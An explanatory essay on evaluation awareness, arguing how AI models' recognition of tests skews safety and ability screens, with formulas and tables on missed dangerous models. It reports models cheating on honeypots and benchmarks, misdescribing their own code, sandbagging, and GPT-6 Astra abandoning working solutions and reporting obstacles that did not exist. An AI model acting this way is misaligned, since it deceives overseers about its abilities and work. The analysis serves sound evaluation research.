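Recognizing a test changes the result only if the model also behaves differently. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real conversations. It misbehaves at a rate *m₁* when it suspects a test and *m₀* when it doesn't. If nothing else about the two settings matters, its misbehaviour rate in tests differs from its rate in deployment by

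*(a − b) × (m₁ − m₀)*

For example, a model might suspect it is being tested in 80% of test runs and 10% of real conversations. If it misbehaves 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 15% of the time when it doesn't, its misbehaviour rate would be 7% in tests and 14% in deployment. If suspicion made it misbehave more often instead, the test would overstate its misbehaviour rate in deployment.

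Researchers know much more about *a* than about the difference between *m₁* and *m₀*. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reports that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model produced the scores using readings of the tested model's internal activity, so they include awareness that the model did not verbalize. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little information about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much, so readers can't use the 43% figure to correct the results.

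### A safety test that made models look worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared an OpenAI test with real use of Codex. Both settings involved long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they suspect a test.

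The models' success depended on what they inferred the test was measuring. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The overall rate was 46.1%. A model that expects an injection may mistake a genuine warning for a planted instruction and ignore it, which would be correct behaviour in a prompt injection test.

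These figures alone don't show that wrong guesses cause failures. Some warnings may have been unclear, which would make both a wrong guess and a failure more likely. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Telling the models they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but naming the correct objective raised success substantially and naming an incorrect one lowered it. The models that most often stated an incorrect objective also had the largest gaps between test and real use.

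The experiment shows that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap those beliefs explain. The test may also have been harder than the loosely matched real cases, and six models are a small sample.

OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models. It would be less useful as a screen with a fixed pass mark, because the gap between test and real-use results varied so much between models. If two models both respected warnings in 50% of test cases, one could respect them in about 60% of real cases and the other in about 87%.

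### One line about a benchmark

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found a change in the more familiar direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), LessWrong forum contributor peralice describes putting the model in a honeypot, a test environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

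| Model | Took a shortcut without the line | Took a shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If the rate without the line is closer to the rate in deployment, a test with such an obvious cue would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five but would hardly change the result for Fable 5.1. A developer that checked a cue's effect on one model could therefore misjudge its effect on the next.

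The result seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that announcing an evaluation made no significant difference, but the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. A model that reads "agent behaviour" can guess that shortcuts will count against it, so the line may have effectively told the model the objective rather than just announcing a test. The models and tasks also differed, and nobody has tried both kinds of statement in both settings.

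The post describes the work as "very tentative" and says it took a couple of days. The experiment covers one environment and one added line, which peralice chose because it was the most revealing change in earlier tests. The line is also blunter than anything a normal test would contain. The post's original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader raised doubts in a comment.

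Other tests in the same post suggest that the model had not simply become honest. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it also cheated on a Terminal-Bench programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not a deliberate trap. It moved work outside the part of the program that the test measured and tailored its solution to the test data. In some honeypot runs, it also misdescribed the numbers in its own code, which at first led peralice to think that the automatic graders had wrongly accused it. A model could therefore cheat less on honeypots because it recognizes them as traps, while behaving much the same elsewhere.

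Earlier experiments on scheming also found that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it, according to the 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This effect makes it harder to judge whether safety training has worked. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognizing the tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to deployment.

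Training on graded tasks can instead make a model behave worse when it recognizes a test. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible. The model learned to cheat on such tasks, but on requests unrelated to grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such things when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was visible in the environment. A test that this model recognized as graded would therefore overstate how dangerous it was to ordinary users.

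### Real, graded and hypothetical requests

Evaluators can also test the effect of context by changing only the description of the situation around a request. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 35 open models. The models complied with the original requests 18.0% of the time. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered the rate to 13.2%, and adding that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Two other framings left the average within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

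The models complied least when told that the situation was real, so these averages do not support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that benchmark results overstate how safely models behave in deployment. The models may simply have taken both additions as a sign that their answer mattered. The "real" framing is also not a good stand-in for deployment, since real users seldom say that the situation is real.

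The effects differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. Of the 140 comparisons (four framings for each of 35 models), 21 were statistically significant. One model's compliance fell by 44.3 percentage points. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, by 30.1 points for Qwen2 7B. Repeating identical harmless prompts changed the results by only 0.14 points on average, so random variation does not explain effects this large.

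The scoring method also mattered. When Nayan and colleagues scored the answers by searching for keywords instead of using a language model as the judge, only one of the 140 comparisons was significant. A developer that used keyword scoring to check whether a model reacts to cues could wrongly conclude that it does not.

A more detailed test of one model shows why screens should count refusals and compliance separately. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 2,587 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the situation was real or hypothetical. It clearly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. But clear compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. Counting refusals would therefore suggest a much larger change in safety than counting harmful answers.

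In another comparison across models, those that were better at classifying transcripts as tests or real use also tended to be less resistant to framing (correlation -0.79). Of the 15 correlations between the study's measures, only this one was significant. Models that are better at recognizing tests may therefore also change their behaviour more, although a model that reads context more closely would probably be both better at classifying transcripts and less resistant to framing for that reason alone.

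As in the OpenAI study, a model's guess about the purpose of a test can matter more than whether it suspects a test at all. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) examines the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on FORTRESS, a set of safety prompts. The model sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the test was about ability. Counting both kinds of remark as "evaluation awareness" would hide this difference.

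### More effort or less on tests of ability

Most screens for dangerous abilities test what a model can do, not how it chooses to behave. A model that recognizes such a test may try harder, because developers train models by rewarding high scores on graded tasks. OpenAI found that as training to improve their abilities continued, o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading, reward and oversight in tests of both ability and alignment. In an extreme case, the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI models became so focused on solving a cybersecurity evaluation that they tried to gain access to information about it, according to Kumari.

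Extra effort from the model is mostly harmless in a screen. The developer wants to know how much help a determined attacker could get, and an attacker would push the model to do its best. A high-effort score is therefore a better estimate of that help than a score based on casual answers.

Recognition could also lower a model's effort. Researchers have shown that language models can underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as Kumari summarizes it, considers that a model might do this on a person's instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring. However, there is little evidence of how often models do so unprompted during a developer's screen.

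GPT-6 Astra is the closest recent example of unprompted underperformance, although the cause seems to have been the subject of the work rather than recognition of a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report from November 2026. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on improving AI abilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as improving AI abilities. Telling the model to be careful increased the gap by half. In real safety work, OpenAI's staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. Its written reasoning usually showed no obvious decision to underperform.

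OpenAI has no evidence that the model was pursuing a strategy. One of its researchers, Marcus Williams, suggests that Astra found the tasks questionable but did not want to refuse openly. Questions about dangerous biology could provoke a similar reluctance. Testing a version of the model that rarely refuses might not solve this problem, because that version could still give half-hearted answers. Losing the same proportion of correct answers would reduce a score of 79%, the human expert level on ProtocolQA, to about 49%.

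### How many dangerous models a screen would miss

Even a small tendency to hide abilities noticeably increases the number of dangerous models a screen misses. Suppose a screen flags 95% of dangerous models when they answer honestly, but 90% of dangerous models recognize the screen, and 10% of those hide their ability well enough to pass. These numbers are illustrative, and the last is the least certain.

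Of 1,000 dangerous models, 900 recognize the screen, and 90 of those hide their ability. The other 910 answer honestly, and the screen flags 95% of them, or about 864. Its hit rate therefore falls from 95% to about 86%, and it misses about 136 dangerous models instead of 50. None of the missed models gets a deep evaluation.

If *s* is the honest hit rate, *r* the share of dangerous models that recognize the screen, and *h* the share of those that hide their ability, the new hit rate is

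*s × (1 − r × h)*

| Recognize the screen | Hide their ability, of those | Dangerous models flagged | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 95% | 50 |
| 90% | 5% | 91% | 93 |
| 45% | 10% | 91% | 93 |
| 90% | 10% | 86% | 136 |
| 90% | 50% | 52% | 478 |

Halving the share of models that recognize the screen raises the hit rate as much as halving the share of those models that then hide their ability. If no model hides its ability, making the screen more realistic does not change the hit rate.

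The formula assumes that models which hide their ability would otherwise have been as easy to catch as the rest. They may instead be the most capable ones, which the screen would almost certainly have flagged if they hadn't hidden their ability. If it would have flagged all 90 of them, the hit rate falls to 86.0% instead of 86.45%, so the assumption makes little difference here. It matters more that models from one developer often share training data and methods, so if one hides its ability, its successors may too. The misses would then come in runs, and an average of 86% could mean years in which the screen works as intended followed by years in which it catches nothing.

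### Why a high score is more informative than a low one

A high score on a test of ability is hard to fake, because a model can't deliberately get a question right without knowing the answer. A low score can come from ignorance, reluctance or deliberate failure. Developers who suspect that a model recognized their screen therefore have more reason to doubt a low score that clears the model than a high score that flags it.

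The difference affects what each result implies about a model. Suppose a developer screens 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and the screen also flags 20% of the 900 harmless ones. As before, 90% of the dangerous models recognize the screen, and the other figures are unchanged.

| Of the dangerous models that recognize the screen | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
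|---|---|---|
| None hide their ability | 35% | 0.7% |
| 10% hide their ability | 32% | 1.8% |
| 50% hide their ability | 22% | 6.2% |

If 10% of dangerous models hide their ability, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is almost the same as if none did, but a model that passes is more than two and a half times as likely to be dangerous. If 50% hide it, a model that passes is about nine times as likely to be dangerous as if none did.

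A high score can still be misleading, because the model may have recalled the answers, used clues in the options or cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five models in an AI Security Institute study cheated. The only consequence of a misleading high score is that the developer runs an unnecessary deep evaluation.

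A score far below chance is also informative because, unlike an ordinary low score, it suggests that the model avoided correct answers or that the test was faulty. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing would produce about 50 correct answers, so a model would be very unlikely to get only 20 right by chance. To avoid the correct options, it would have to know at least some of them.

Tests of conduct lack this asymmetry. If a model ignores a warning in a test, that shows it can do so, but not how often it does so in real use. Hsu and Arnesen's six models behaved better in real use than in the test, while Fable 5.2 may behave worse. Apart from cheating and similar errors, a developer can treat an ability test score as a lower bound, but has no reason to treat a misbehaviour rate as a lower or upper bound without a comparison from deployment.

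### Lower thresholds and random deep evaluations

Evaluators can respond to doubtful passes by lowering the score at which the screen flags a model. This catches dangerous models that answered honestly but scored just below the old threshold, as well as some that held back only a little. But a model that hides its ability completely will still pass, and the screen will flag more models that are harmless.

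Another response is to randomly choose some of the models that passed the screen and evaluate them in depth. This can catch a model however well it hid its ability in the screen. But most of the chosen models will be harmless, so most of the in-depth evaluations will find nothing.

The costs depend on how common hiding is. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the honest hit rate from 95% to 99% and doubles the share of harmless models flagged from 20% to 40%. With the same 1,000 models, and deep evaluations that never miss, the developer would need the following number of additional deep evaluations for each additional dangerous model found:

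| Of the dangerous models that recognize the screen | With a lower threshold | With random selection |
|---|---|---|
| None hide their ability | 46 | 145 |
| 10% hide their ability | 50 | 54 |
| 50% hide their ability | 83 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold is the better use of money if the screen's mistakes are mostly ordinary errors, and random selection is better if hiding is common. At 10%, the two cost about the same per dangerous model found.

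For a developer that screens 20 models a year, the lower threshold would add about four deep evaluations in the 10% case, and randomly checking one in ten of the models that passed would add one or two. If each evaluation took four weeks, the lower threshold would add about 15 weeks of testing a year and the random checks about six. But the random checks would catch only a tenth of the dangerous models that passed the screen. Checking every model that passed would take about 15 deep evaluations a year, which would remove most of the savings that justified the screen.

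Random checks also help the developer estimate how often the screen misses a dangerous model. If 73 models chosen at random from those that passed all proved harmless, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than about 4% of the models that passed were dangerous. At one or two checks a year, though, collecting that evidence would take decades, and the models would change in the meantime. Several developers could collect it sooner by pooling their results, if their screens and models were similar enough.

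Both sets of figures rest on optimistic assumptions about the deep evaluation. Models recognize many expensive tests as readily as cheap ones, and a model that hid its ability in the screen may hide it again. If the deep evaluation caught only half of such models, random selection in the 10% case would take about 81 deep evaluations, instead of 54, to find each dangerous model. Lowering the threshold would still take about 50 for each additional dangerous model found, because the additional dangerous models it flags in this example had answered the screen honestly.
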